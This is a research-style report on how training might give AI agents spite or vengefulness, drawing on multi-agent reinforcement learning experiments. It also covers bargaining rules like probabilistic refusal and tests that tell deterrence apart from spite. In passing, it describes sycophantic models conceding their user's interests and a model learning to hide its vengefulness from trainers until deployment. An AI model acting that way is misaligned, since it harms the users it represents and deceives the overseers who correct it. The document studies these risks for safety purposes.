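Nobody writes a spite weight into a language model, so a model that has one must have acquired it in training. Macé and colleagues propose four ways this could happen: spite could make other agents give way, it could raise an agent's score directly, the agent could learn it from people, or it could be a by-product of learning something else. They care more about the preferences a system ends up with than about how it behaves in one setting, because agents generally work to preserve their preferences. But most experiments show only whether trained agents punish and what they lose by punishing.

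### Spite that makes other agents give way

The first route applies the commitment argument to training. Suppose two agents play a version of Chicken in which each either insists or gives way. If both give way, each gets 3. If only one insists, it gets 5 and the other gets 1. If both insist, each gets 0. An agent with a spite weight (σ) above 1/5 always insists, because it would rather both get nothing than get 1 while its partner gets 5. A partner that knows this and cares only about its own payoff gives way, so the spiteful agent gets 5, the highest payoff in the game.

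In Chicken, the harder one player pushes, the less the other gains by pushing, a property called strategic substitution. Macé and colleagues expect training on many such games to favour spite. As in the indirect evolutionary approach, training has this effect only if the agent's partners can observe or learn its disposition and the agent is scored after they have adjusted to it.

Ordinary reinforcement learning, which makes an action more likely if reward follows it, may not teach an agent to punish at a loss. Such punishment lowers the agent's reward immediately, while its partners may take thousands of games to start behaving better, so the algorithm can't easily connect the punishment to the improvement. A developer who trains many agents and keeps the most successful ones would select more directly for the long-run benefit of punishing.

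*Investigating the Impact of Direct Punishment on the Emergence of Cooperation* (Dasgupta and Musolesi, 2023) tested whether agents would learn to punish at a loss. Five agents played a repeated prisoner's dilemma in pairs, for 2,000 episodes of ten rounds each. After each round, an agent could give up 10 points to take 3 from its partner, from a member of another pair, or from either, depending on the version. If the target had defected, the punisher got back 7 points in one scheme, for a net loss of 3, and 12 in the other, for a net gain of 2.

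Every population learned to punish defectors and became cooperative when punishing earned points, but none did either when it lost points. Punishing also improved an agent's public reputation, which agents used to choose partners in some versions, but this didn't make up for the loss of 3 points. Agents chose partners only once every ten rounds, so any benefit from a better reputation came well after the loss.

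The same caution applies to a better-known experiment by Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2020), in *Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement*. Their agents learned to punish others for eating forbidden berries, but an agent gained a net 15 points for punishing a rule-breaker and lost 20 for punishing anyone else. Because punishing rule-breakers earned a net reward, it is not costly punishment by this report's definitions.

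In *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018) built the motive in by adding Fehr and Schmidt's utility function to the reward of agents in two small video games. In one game, Harvest, five agents collect apples, which grow back faster when more apples remain nearby and never grow back in an area that has been stripped bare. An agent can give up 1 point to fine another agent 50 points, so fining is worthwhile at any σ above 0.02.

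Agents that cared only about their own apples overharvested. Adding a single agent with a strong dislike of earning less than others (α = 5) made the harvest sustainable, because it fined the others when they took too much. The fines also destroyed a large amount of the group's earnings. In the other game, where agents had to clean a river before apples would grow, the same dislike didn't help, because fining agents for not cleaning does little to make cleaning attractive.

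This is good evidence that one punitive agent can change how the others learn to behave, which the commitment route requires. But Hughes and colleagues report results for the whole group, so it isn't clear whether the punitive agent earned more than it would have without its dislike of being behind. If it earned less, selection on individual earnings would remove the trait. They also leave open whether such a preference would evolve among agents that didn't start with it.

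### Rewards for finishing ahead

Training can also select for spite even if the spite doesn't change anyone's behaviour. Suppose an agent can give up 1 point to remove 3 from its only rival. This lowers its score by 1 but improves its score relative to the rival's by 2. A developer who keeps the agents with the highest absolute scores selects against doing this, while one who keeps the winner of each pair selects for it.

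In larger groups, the result depends on how the developer measures success. If an agent in a group of n gives up 1 point to remove 3 points from another member, the average of the others falls by 3/(n − 1). The agent's lead over that average therefore changes by 3/(n − 1) − 1, so it grows only if n is below 4.

| Agents in the group | Change in own score | Change in the others' average | Change in lead |
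|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | −1 | −3 | +2 |
| 3 | −1 | −1.5 | +0.5 |
| 4 | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| 5 | −1 | −0.75 | −0.25 |

Larger groups offer less protection against spite if only the top scorer survives, as in the case Macé and colleagues describe. Suppose ten agents compete, one has 20 points, its closest rival has 21, and nobody else has more than 15. The second-placed agent can win by 19 to 18 by giving up 1 point to remove 3 from the leader. It would gain nothing by attacking any of the other eight, so this kind of selection favours hostility towards close rivals rather than towards everyone.

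Ranking agents rewards harm only if they can affect each other's scores. If a developer gives each agent its own copy of a coding task and keeps the best, an agent can win only by writing better code. The risk comes from tournaments, markets and games where agents share an environment.

Training on zero-sum games, in which one side's gain is always the other's loss, can't distinguish a spiteful agent from a selfish one. Because the agent's payoff x and its opponent's payoff y always add up to zero, a spiteful agent's utility x − σy equals (1 + σ)x, which leads to the same choices as pure self-interest for any σ of zero or more. The agent might learn to want its opponent's loss, its own gain or both, and the difference would appear only once it played a game in which both sides could gain.

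Hammond and colleagues similarly warn that competitive training could select for vengefulness, aggression and spite towards outsiders in AI systems, as they think evolution plausibly did in humans. They think this applies especially if developers select on relative performance or give agents directly opposed goals. They don't claim to have shown that training has this effect, and they list as largely unanswered the question of whether agents rewarded for relative performance are more prone to conflict than agents rewarded for absolute performance.

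The evidence from language models is indirect. According to Hammond and colleagues, Fu and colleagues (2023) found that models became more aggressive bargainers after repeatedly playing a simple negotiation game and critiquing their own play. But a model may bargain aggressively just to get a larger share, so this isn't evidence of spite. Vallinder and Hughes (2024) put models in a repeated social dilemma and passed successful strategies to later generations. Groups of Claude agents kept cooperating about 80 to 90 percent of the time, GPT-4 groups started at around 70 percent and declined, and Gemini groups often fell below 60 percent. The effect of selection evidently depends on the starting model.

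Competitive training may also influence language models less than the two-agent example suggests. In *Playing social deduction games with reinforcement fine-tuned large language models*, Yu and Li (2026) trained models on games in which players have hidden roles and vote against suspected opponents. Rewarding only wins and losses didn't reliably make the models better players. Yu and Li attribute this to the final result being a sparse and noisy signal. A signal too weak to teach a model to win would probably also be too weak to teach it to win through spite. Rewarding the models for reading and influencing other players worked better, so developers have a reason to add more detailed social rewards. The effect on spite would then depend on whether those rewards favour harming opponents.

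### Learning revenge from people

Human writing contains a lot of revenge, so a model trained to predict it has to predict that people sometimes retaliate at a loss to themselves. Macé and colleagues suggest that a model trained to imitate such people might acquire a spiteful objective because that objective reproduces their behaviour well. Coletta and colleagues trained small networks on GPT-4's impersonations of people, and the networks acquired a rejection threshold through roughly this kind of imitation, although copying refusals doesn't require any particular motive.

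Fine-tuning on a relatively small set of examples can also change a large model's apparent preferences. *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (2025) describes two versions of GPT-4o, one fine-tuned to act on a self-interested utility function and the other on a moral one. The fine-tuning substantially shifted the preferences that the researchers estimated from the models' choices in three games. Both versions still sometimes chose actions that didn't fit their stated beliefs, and the researchers suspect this happened because the training examples were too few and too uniform.

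The experiment didn't include a vengeful agent, but the method isn't specific to moral preferences. A few hundred examples of people punishing cheats at a loss to themselves might well make a model do the same. It is harder to predict whether the model would then punish in situations unlike the examples.

Training on human data could also make a model's behaviour look spiteful without teaching it revenge. Negotiators often overestimate how far one side's gain is the other's loss, which psychologists call the fixed-pie error. A model that learned this error might reject an offer that benefits both sides because it treats the other side's gain as its own loss. Hammond and colleagues mention the error alongside people's tendency to judge fairness in their own favour. Together, the two biases could make an agent see wrongs where an impartial observer would see none, which would be dangerous if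 the agent were also vengeful.

Agents can learn from each other's punishments too. In *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions* (Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues, 2021), every agent in a group had access to a public record of who had punished whom. Each agent used the record to train a network that predicted whether the group would punish a given act. The agent received a bonus for punishing acts that its network predicted the group would punish, and a penalty twice as large for punishing other acts.

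In one of their games, agents could plant red, green or blue berries, and each colour grew faster the more of it there was. Half the agents got twice as much reward from red berries as from the others, and half got twice as much from green. Groups with the bonus concentrated on a single colour more often and earned more, even after subtracting what they lost to punishment. They punished about as often as groups without the bonus, so the improvement must have come from their choice of whom to punish.

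But some of these groups settled on blue, which no agent preferred. If the agents happened to plant blue early on and punished those who planted nothing, the classifiers learned to approve of blue, and the bonus then led agents to enforce planting it. This isn't quite spite, because the bonus rewards the act of punishing and not the target's loss, but it shows how a motive to punish what others punish can lead agents to enforce a rule that benefits none of them. Groups that learned different rules by chance could then come into conflict over them.

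### Punishments that training never tests

The last route is a failure of generalization, in which training produces a disposition that works well in the situations training covers but badly elsewhere. Macé and colleagues illustrate this with grim trigger, the strategy of defecting permanently after a single offence.

Suppose two agents play 100 rounds of the earlier prisoner's dilemma (3 points each if both cooperate, 1 each if both defect, and 5 for the defector and 0 for the cooperator if only one defects). After any defection, both stop cooperating for two rounds, for ten rounds or for good, depending on their policy. Even two rounds are enough to deter a deliberate defection in the middle of the game, since the defector gains 2 points and then loses 4 over the next two rounds.

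| Length of the punishment | Joint score if nobody defects | Joint score after one accidental defection in round 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Two rounds | 600 | 591 |
| Ten rounds | 600 | 559 |
| Permanent | 600 | 239 |

If nobody defects during training, all three policies earn 600 points, so the reward doesn't favour any of them. An agent could therefore finish training with the permanent punishment policy, and the pair would lose 361 points after the first accident in deployment. Macé and colleagues add that an intrinsic wish to punish might be simpler for a network to learn than how to calculate which punishment would deter. If so, training could favour vengefulness among policies that earn the same reward.

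The example depends on training being free of accidents, but reinforcement learners usually choose some actions at random to explore. At the end of training, Dasgupta and Musolesi's agents still chose their moves in the prisoner's dilemma at random about 1 percent of the time. At that rate, two agents playing 100 rounds would between them defect by accident about once per game, so the permanent policy would earn much less than the milder ones and training could correct it. Random moves are much less likely to produce an elaborate provocation, such as an attack on an agent's servers. The problem is therefore most serious for responses to rare and severe provocations, where excessive punishment would also do the most damage.

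A disposition to punish may weaken when it goes unused and uncorrected, instead of remaining harsh. When Vinitsky and colleagues let their classifiers keep learning throughout training, in a game about cleaning up pollution, the group's earnings rose sharply and then fell. They suggest that once punishment had eliminated a behaviour, the classifiers may have stopped seeing examples of it and forgotten to punish it, so the behaviour came back. They couldn't confirm this, and the classifiers may instead have learned from stray punishments of cooperative agents.

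When Dasgupta and Musolesi's agents could punish only members of other pairs, cooperation spread quickly, but some agents went on punishing cooperators until the end of training. The researchers suggest that defection became rare before all the agents had seen enough of it to learn whom to punish. When agents could punish only their own partners, defection lasted longer. These agents often punished cooperators at first but later learned to punish only defectors, apparently because they had more defection to learn from.

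Köster and colleagues found a related benefit from extra practice. One berry in their game was poisonous, but the poison took effect only 100 steps after an agent ate it, so agents had difficulty learning which berry to avoid. A rule against eating it helped because other agents punished offenders immediately. When a second rule banned a harmless berry, agents learned to punish and comply faster and more reliably in the middle stages of training. The published version, *Spurious normativity enhances learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents* (2022), also concludes that apparently pointless rules can help agents learn to enforce and follow rules.

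Agents in this game punished the harmless offence for the same reason as the harmful one. Both offences changed the offender's colour as it appeared to the other agents, and punishing either earned the same reward. Nothing in training gave agents a reason to distinguish offences by whether they hurt anyone. An agent trained this way might continue to punish marked offenders after the rule had stopped being useful, though it would presumably stop if the reward were removed and training continued.

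Human vengefulness may be a failure of generalization. People who take revenge often say they want to deter future harm, but the review by Jackson, Choi and Gelfand cites evidence that they supply this justification afterwards. The review also reports that vengeful people often feel less safe from future harm than others. If revenge evolved because it deterred attacks, it no longer depends closely on whether it deters them. Hammond and colleagues accept that a willingness to punish is often essential for cooperation, but call vengefulness "a crude instrument" for this purpose, because carefully calibrated punishment could avoid unnecessary losses.

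### Training that makes agents yield

Developers also train language models to be helpful and agreeable, which could push them in the opposite direction. Hammond and colleagues note that human preferences can reinforce sycophancy, a tendency to flatter and agree with the user. They raise it as a possible harm to society and don't discuss bargaining, but it could also make an agent a poor negotiator. A model that has learned to satisfy whoever it is talking to might respond to a seller's complaint about a low offer by raising the offer at its own user's expense.

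Some of the earlier results fit this explanation. Most of the models compared with people in ultimatum games accepted lower offers than people did, and GPT-4o rarely punished a partner who had returned nothing to it. But GPT-4o punished nearly every offender when it was a bystander, so if preference training made it yielding, it did so mainly when GPT-4o itself was treated badly. The link to preference training is speculative, because these experiments didn't compare the same model before and after that training.

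Hughes and colleagues show more clearly what yielding can lead to, again with a built-in motive: they made some agents dislike being ahead of others. When all five agents in a group had this trait, two of them consistently cleaned the river, and the group did well without losing much to fines. But these agents were easy to exploit, and the approach worked only if a large proportion of the group shared the trait. A group of agents trained to be considerate might likewise do well until a selfish agent joined.

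A single model usually learns from human writing first and from people's preferences later, and some models then train on competitive tasks. Macé and colleagues distinguish two possibilities for how a system's final goals form. If training is highly path-dependent, motives that develop early can become lasting goals, and later training may only teach the system to act as its developers want while it keeps those goals. If training isn't highly path-dependent, the final goals depend on what the training objective rewards and the kinds of solutions that networks tend to find, so the order of the stages matters much less.

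The experiments with small agents don't settle this. When Dasgupta and Musolesi's agents could punish only their own partners, they largely stopped punishing cooperators once they had learned that punishing defectors was profitable, so an early habit didn't last. Some of the groups trained by Vinitsky and colleagues kept a rule that had begun by accident, but the researchers had stopped the classifiers from learning partway through training, which made the agents' early ideas of right and wrong permanent by design. Also, both experiments measured behaviour, which an agent could change without changing its goals.

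A limited search found no study that tracked how a large language model's willingness to punish changes during training. Developers could do this fairly easily by saving a copy of the model after each training stage and giving every copy the same choices about punishment, varying how much of its own payoff it must give up to punish. If the copies trained on competitive tasks gave up more to harm a rival than earlier copies did, including in games where both sides could gain, that would be direct evidence that rewards in training can produce spite.

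## Whether exploitation can be deterred without spite

If training can make an agent vengeful, developers may want to remove the vengefulness without leaving the agent open to exploitation. The case for commitment allows this, because it only requires opponents to expect that the agent will refuse a bad deal or punish a cheat. An agent could do both as a matter of policy, without valuing anyone's loss.

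### Refusing just often enough

Suppose a responder regards 5 out of 10 as fair and is offered 4. If she always accepts such offers, proposers who know this will never offer 5. If she always refuses them, both players get nothing, even when the proposer sincerely thinks 4 is fair. In *Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation* (2013), Eliezer Yudkowsky suggested a middle course in which the responder accepts an unfair deal only if the proposer also does worse than it would have under the fair one.

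His example is a prisoner's dilemma in which two players can make binding agreements over four rounds. Each earns 12 if both always cooperate and 8 if both always defect. Suppose one player demands a deal that gives it 14 and its partner 9. The partner should refuse, although 9 is more than 8, because accepting would reward the demand. But the partner can safely accept a deal that gives it 10 and the other player 11, because the other player would still earn less than the 12 it would have earned by dealing fairly.

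An ultimatum game offers no such in-between deals, but the responder can create one by accepting only some of the time. Let f be the share she considers fair, s the share on offer and p the probability that she accepts. A fair offer earns the proposer 1 − f, and an unfair one earns him p(1 − s) on average. The unfair offer doesn't pay if

p < (1 − f)/(1 − s)

The table gives this limit for a sum of 10 and a fair share of 5. A formula in Yudkowsky's *Ultimatum Game* keeps the probability just below the limit, and slightly further below it for worse offers. The last column shows human acceptance rates he cites.

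| Offer | Limit on p | Responder's average at the limit | Average amount destroyed | People accept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 83% | 3.3 | 1.7 | 79% |
| 3 | 71% | 2.1 | 2.9 | 45% |
| 2 | 62.5% | 1.25 | 3.75 | 27% |
| 1 | 56% | 0.6 | 4.4 | 20% |

Flat rejection destroys all 10 units every time, whatever the offer. If the proposer offers 4 because he honestly disagrees about what is fair, the rule avoids more than four-fifths of that loss.

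The saving comes with a weaker deterrent. A proposer who offers 4 loses the 5 units he could have kept if he faces flat rejection, but almost nothing under the rule. If he overestimates his chance of acceptance by just five percentage points, he expects to earn about 5.3 from the low offer and will make it. A spiteful proposer is also harder to deter. With a spite weight (σ) of 0.25, he values an equal split at 3.75 and an accepted offer of 4 at 5, so the responder would have to accept less than 75 percent of the time to deter him.

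She also has to allow for more lenient responders. Suppose most responders accept an offer of 3 in 70 percent of cases, which leaves the proposer with 4.90 on average. Yudkowsky calculates that if more than 1 in 14 responders accept it 90 percent of the time, and the proposer can't tell who they are, the low offer earns more than an even split. He describes the human pattern as more vengeful than his rule but thinks it may make sense because some responders are more lenient. If ordinary responders accepted an offer of 3 only 45 percent of the time, it wouldn't earn more than an even split until nearly half of all responders accepted everything.

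Proposers can use the same rule against responders who demand too much. In the earlier discussion of commitment, a responder known to refuse anything below 9 got 9. Under Yudkowsky's rule, the proposer would offer her 9 no more than 55 percent of the time, so she would average less than 5 and gain nothing by demanding so much. The rule would also change the earlier population of firm and flexible agents. If flexible agents accepted a demand for 6 slightly less than five-sixths of the time, firm agents would earn under 5 from them and nothing from each other, so being flexible would always be better. The rule therefore gives agents a reason to stop at a fair share, which the commitment argument alone did not, as long as enough agents on both sides follow it.

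### Dice, promises and fair shares

When a responder receives an offer of 4 and her dice roll calls for refusal, she would still rather have the 4 units if she doesn't care about the proposer's loss. Yudkowsky justifies refusing with logical decision theory, under which an agent chooses as if it were selecting the policy that others predict. The responder refuses because a policy of giving in would have brought her worse offers. Arbital's *Introduction to Logical Decision Theory for Economists* therefore describes a responder who refuses 4 units 17 percent of the time as having a reputation for acting rationally, not for "useful irrationality". But Yudkowsky assumes that both players know each other's algorithms, and he acknowledges that nobody has formally derived the equilibrium. A proposer who can't inspect the responder's algorithm has to take her word that she would refuse.

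The randomness is hard to verify too. In *Probabilistic Negotiation*, an employee at a financial technology company describes trying the rule on a manager before a performance review. The employee promised to stay for certain after a top rating, with a 90 percent chance after an average one, and with a 50 percent chance after being put on an improvement plan. The employee got an average rating, rolled a ten-sided die, and stayed. The manager never saw the roll, so the employee could have ignored it.

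The employee had offered to use a cryptographic commitment, and AI agents could do this routinely. Before receiving the offer, the responder would choose a secret random number and publish its hash, a fingerprint that doesn't reveal the number. The proposer would send its own random number with the offer, and a fixed formula would combine the two numbers to decide the outcome, so neither side could control the result. The responder could still accept the offer when the result called for rejection, unless ordinary code outside the model blocked the deal.

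The hardest part is choosing a defensible f. Yudkowsky's 2013 post assumes a "magical" solution that identifies the fair outcome. Half is an obvious choice when two people split $10 from an experimenter, but the right choice is less obvious in most bargains. In *Ultimatum Game*, he imagines a used car worth $5,000 to its seller and $8,000 to the only buyer. An offer of $5,300 gives the seller a tenth of the $3,000 gain from trade, so she should accept it less than 56 percent of the time. If the car is worth only $6,000 to the buyer, the same offer gives her 30 percent of the gain, and the limit rises to 71 percent. The buyer therefore has a reason to understate what the car is worth to him.

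The rule also fails if refusal doesn't hurt the proposer. If he can take the same low offer to one responder after another without losing anything by it, he will eventually find one whose randomized choice is to accept. Yudkowsky therefore insists that the responder take the proposer's alternatives into account when she works out what an unfair deal is worth to him.

### Punishment with a ceiling and an end

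Agents that deal with each other repeatedly can choose how much harm to return. To deter exploitation, the expected punishment has to exceed the offender's gain, and anything beyond that is waste. If an opponent gains 6 units by making its victim lose 8, and the victim always notices, a punishment of just over 6 is enough. If the victim notices only three times in four, the punishment has to be just over 8, because three quarters of 8 is 6.

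Punishment should also end. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma from earlier sections, an offender does best to keep defecting if its partner will never cooperate again. If the partner withdraws cooperation for only two rounds, the offender can then go back to earning 3 points a round by cooperating. Stating the length in advance helps because the offender then knows that good behaviour will be worthwhile. Some of the human feuds described earlier might have ended sooner if players could have signalled such a limit.

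Making an exploiter compensate its victim can deter exploitation as effectively as destroying the exploiter's payoff. Suppose the opponent that gained 6 units has to transfer to its victim the full 8 that the victim lost. The opponent ends 2 units worse off than if it had done nothing, the victim recovers its loss, and their combined loss is 2 units. If the victim instead destroys 8 units of the opponent's payoff, the opponent still ends 2 units worse off, but the combined loss is at least 10. However, an offender may refuse to compensate its victim unless the victim can threaten something worse. Macé and colleagues listed the design of good punishment policies among their future work, and the problem remains largely open.

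DiGiovanni, one of Macé's co-authors, proposes keeping the threat but removing most of the damage. His *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* (2026) concerns changes to bargaining that leave every party better off, whatever strategies they started with. In one version, agents make their usual demands, but if they fail to agree, they accept the result of a simulated war instead of fighting a real one. In the earlier model of a fight over 1 unit, with even odds and losses of 0.1 on each side, each agent would average 0.50 after a breakdown instead of 0.40. The agents would still have to bargain as if the war were real, because if each treated the simulation as harmless, it would refuse anything below 0.50, and the bargaining range would shrink to an even split. DiGiovanni considers it an open question when agents would trust each other to do this.

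Another approach is to use surrogate goals. An agent designs its successor to care about a new goal slightly more than the original one, so that opponents aim their threats at the new goal. In *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*, Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026) examine how to build surrogate goals into agents based on language models.

Both ideas suit opponents that threaten harm only to get their way. An agent with σ above 1 would prefer the real war to the simulated one, because the simulation spares its opponent as much as it spares the agent. An agent that wants to cause the original harm also has no reason to redirect its threat to a substitute.

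### Telling deterrence from spite

Developers who want to keep one motive for punishing and remove the other need a way to distinguish them. Suppose an agent can pay to remove D units from an offender and expects the punishment to bring it V units in later dealings. The most it will pay is

V + σD

Suppose D is 30 and V is 20. A purely instrumental punisher will pay up to 20 to punish, while a vengeful agent that ignores the future and has a σ of 0.5 will pay up to 15. *Outraged AI* and similar experiments can measure whether agents punish less as the price rises, but this doesn't identify the motive, because both kinds of agent do so. To tell them apart, the experimenter should set V to zero before raising the price. The instrumental punisher will then pay nothing, while the vengeful one will still pay up to 15, or up to 30 if D doubles.

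An experimenter can set V to zero by making the encounter final or by hiding the punishment from the target and everyone else. Li and Shirado's prompts already come close to making the encounter final, since they describe an interaction that ends with the penalty phase. The table shows the prediction for each motive when punishing requires a modest payment.

| Motive | Hidden from everyone | No future dealings | Offender has already paid compensation |
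|---|---|---|---|
| Instrumental punishment | stops | stops | stops if the offence no longer pays |
| Vengefulness | continues | continues | may continue |
| Generalized spite | continues | continues | continues |
| Inequity aversion | continues while behind | continues while behind | stops once level |
| Keeping to a policy | continues | continues | depends on the policy |

The main risk in testing for spite is mistaking deterrence for it. An agent that follows Yudkowsky's rule would refuse a bad offer even in a final, secret round, because it is keeping to a policy that others might have predicted. Macé and colleagues say that such "updateless" punishment might be desirable in principle, though hard to train. A test that only removed future interactions would count the refusal as spite. To tell the two apart, the experimenter could let the agent give up a small part of its payoff to do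 extra harm after it has carried out its punishment. An agent that is only keeping to a policy of deterrence has no reason to accept, but a vengeful one may.

A test that makes the victim choose between compensation and harming the offender can miss weaker spite. Suppose an offender took 8 units, and the victim can either take them back or give up 2 more to destroy 24 of the offender's. Only an agent with a σ above 0.625 would prefer the second option, so one with a σ of 0.5 would choose compensation and appear harmless. A better test compensates the victim first and then lets it give up 1 unit to destroy 3 of the offender's, which any agent with a σ above 1/3 would do. Letting the victim destroy more for each unit it gives up would expose even weaker spite.

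A model may also not believe the claim that an encounter is final, or it may carry over a habit from repeated encounters, as people perhaps do. For an AI agent, that claim may even be false, because other copies of the model will keep bargaining and opponents can learn from what this copy did.

Tests for spite need trials in which nobody has done anything wrong. The small models that Teo tested sometimes punished high contributors in the first round. An experimenter who looked only at later rounds could have mistaken this for revenge. Teo also varied the sanction's name ("deduction", "fee", "points" or "punishment") while keeping the payoffs fixed. Tests for spite should do the same, since a model might respond to the word alone.

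Motives inferred by fitting a formula to choices can be wrong. In *Inferring Hidden Motives* (2025), a third of choosers appeared to put negative weight on another person's payoff, but 11 percent appeared to put negative weight on their *own*, which no strategy would explain. Some of those choosers may have wanted to lose, but confusion or a poorly fitting model seems at least as likely, and either could also inflate the estimate of spite.

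### Changing what training rewards

Macé and colleagues suggest several changes to training aimed at the routes to spite described in the previous section. The simplest is to select agents on their absolute scores, so that an agent is no longer more likely to win by lowering its own score to harm a rival.

Absolute scores don't deter spite when it makes other agents give way, as in Chicken, because the spiteful agent earns more. Macé and colleagues would remove such games from training. But real disputes over scarce resources often have this structure, and an agent that hasn't practiced them might handle them badly. Developers could instead change how the agent's training partners respond. In the earlier version of Chicken, two agents that give way get 3 each, and one that insists gets 5 if its partner gives way and nothing otherwise. If partners gave way to an insistent agent less than 60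 percent of the time, it would average under 3, and training would stop rewarding its spite. This applies Yudkowsky's rule to training, and it would need to be tested with real learning algorithms.

Another proposal, from Macé and colleagues, is to replace zero-sum games with tasks that teach the same skills, except for games that safety methods rely on, such as debate, in which AI systems argue against each other before a judge. They would also reward agents for benefiting others. This reward has to apply in games where both sides can gain, because in a zero-sum game every point for the opponent is a point lost. There, adding 20 percent of the opponent's score to an agent's reward, for example, would multiply all the agent's payoffs by 0.8 and would not change which move is best.

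Developers of agents that learn from people can filter out vengeful demonstrations or instruct the demonstrators not to give them. Coletta and colleagues trained networks that copied whatever threshold their examples contained, so filtering should have some effect. But a refusal looks the same whatever the motive, so a broad filter could remove every refusal, and an agent trained without any may learn to accept anything. A more sensible filter would keep refusals of bad terms and remove examples in which people go on hurting someone who has already backed down. Even then, a language model's pretraining will have included a lot of text about revenge.

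Developers could also search for situations that provoke a model into conflict and penalize spiteful responses. For example, a single staged defection would expose the policy of permanent punishment, which ordinary training can miss. But the penalty is only as good as the test for spite, and a penalty that is too broad would also train away deterrence. A model that already understands what its trainers reward might also learn to hide its vengefulness until deployment. Changes to early training could therefore matter more than penalties at the end, if early motives influence a model's final goals. Macé and colleagues consider this very uncertain.

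### Whether a less spiteful AI gets worse deals

Macé and colleagues accept that a less spiteful AI system might get worse offers, but they still think reducing spite is moderately more likely to do good than harm, partly because they expect rivals to react little to the change. As discussed in an earlier section, that expectation is plausible in some settings and weak in others.

That reply is also hard to reconcile with their worry that training will favour spite because it makes other agents back down. If other agents hardly react to spite, training can't reward it for that effect. Both claims can be true only if the agent's training partners learn much more about it than its later rivals do.

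Their other reply, that the worse deals would mostly fall on misaligned systems, is weak because developers can't apply the change to those systems alone. They would have to train it in before knowing whether the model is aligned, so an aligned system could end up less able to protect human interests. The reply also works only if developers can make a misaligned AI less spiteful when they have failed to control its other goals, and Macé and colleagues say they aren't confident of this.

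A better answer is to replace the spite with a policy of rejecting low offers with a known probability. If rivals can detect that a spiteful agent would reject a low offer, they can probably detect this policy too. If they can detect neither, removing the spite doesn't change the offers they make. The exception is a rival that can recognize a vengeful temperament but can't verify a promise to follow the policy. Spite would then keep some bargaining advantage, because a vengeful agent wants to carry out its threat and doesn't need anyone to enforce it.

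### Whether people accept refusals from a machine

A policy of refusal also requires people on both sides of a deal to tolerate it. Niszczota and Antoniou (2026), in *Do people expect different behavior from large language models*, asked 1,505 Americans how socially appropriate it was to reject various offers in an ultimatum game. Participants earned a bonus for matching the most common answer, which encouraged them to report the shared norm instead of their own view. Niszczota and Antoniou had expected participants to rate rejection by a language model acting for someone as less appropriate than rejection by a person. Across all the offers, they found no significant difference (p = 0.171).

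People may still judge the language model slightly more harshly. For offers of 0 to 2 out of 10, where a refusal is most likely, its average rating was about 0.1 lower on a scale from −1 to 1. None of these differences was significant after correction for multiple tests, but the tests could have missed a small effect.

In a separate experiment with 1,153 people in Britain, participants judged stingy splits less appropriate when a language model made them on someone's behalf and the recipient couldn't refuse. Together, the results suggest that people dislike a machine imposing unfair terms more than they dislike a machine rejecting them.

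The participants rated hypothetical cases in which a machine decided to refuse a fixed sum. Someone who has just lost a good deal because an agent refused it at random might be less understanding, particularly if the agent was their own.
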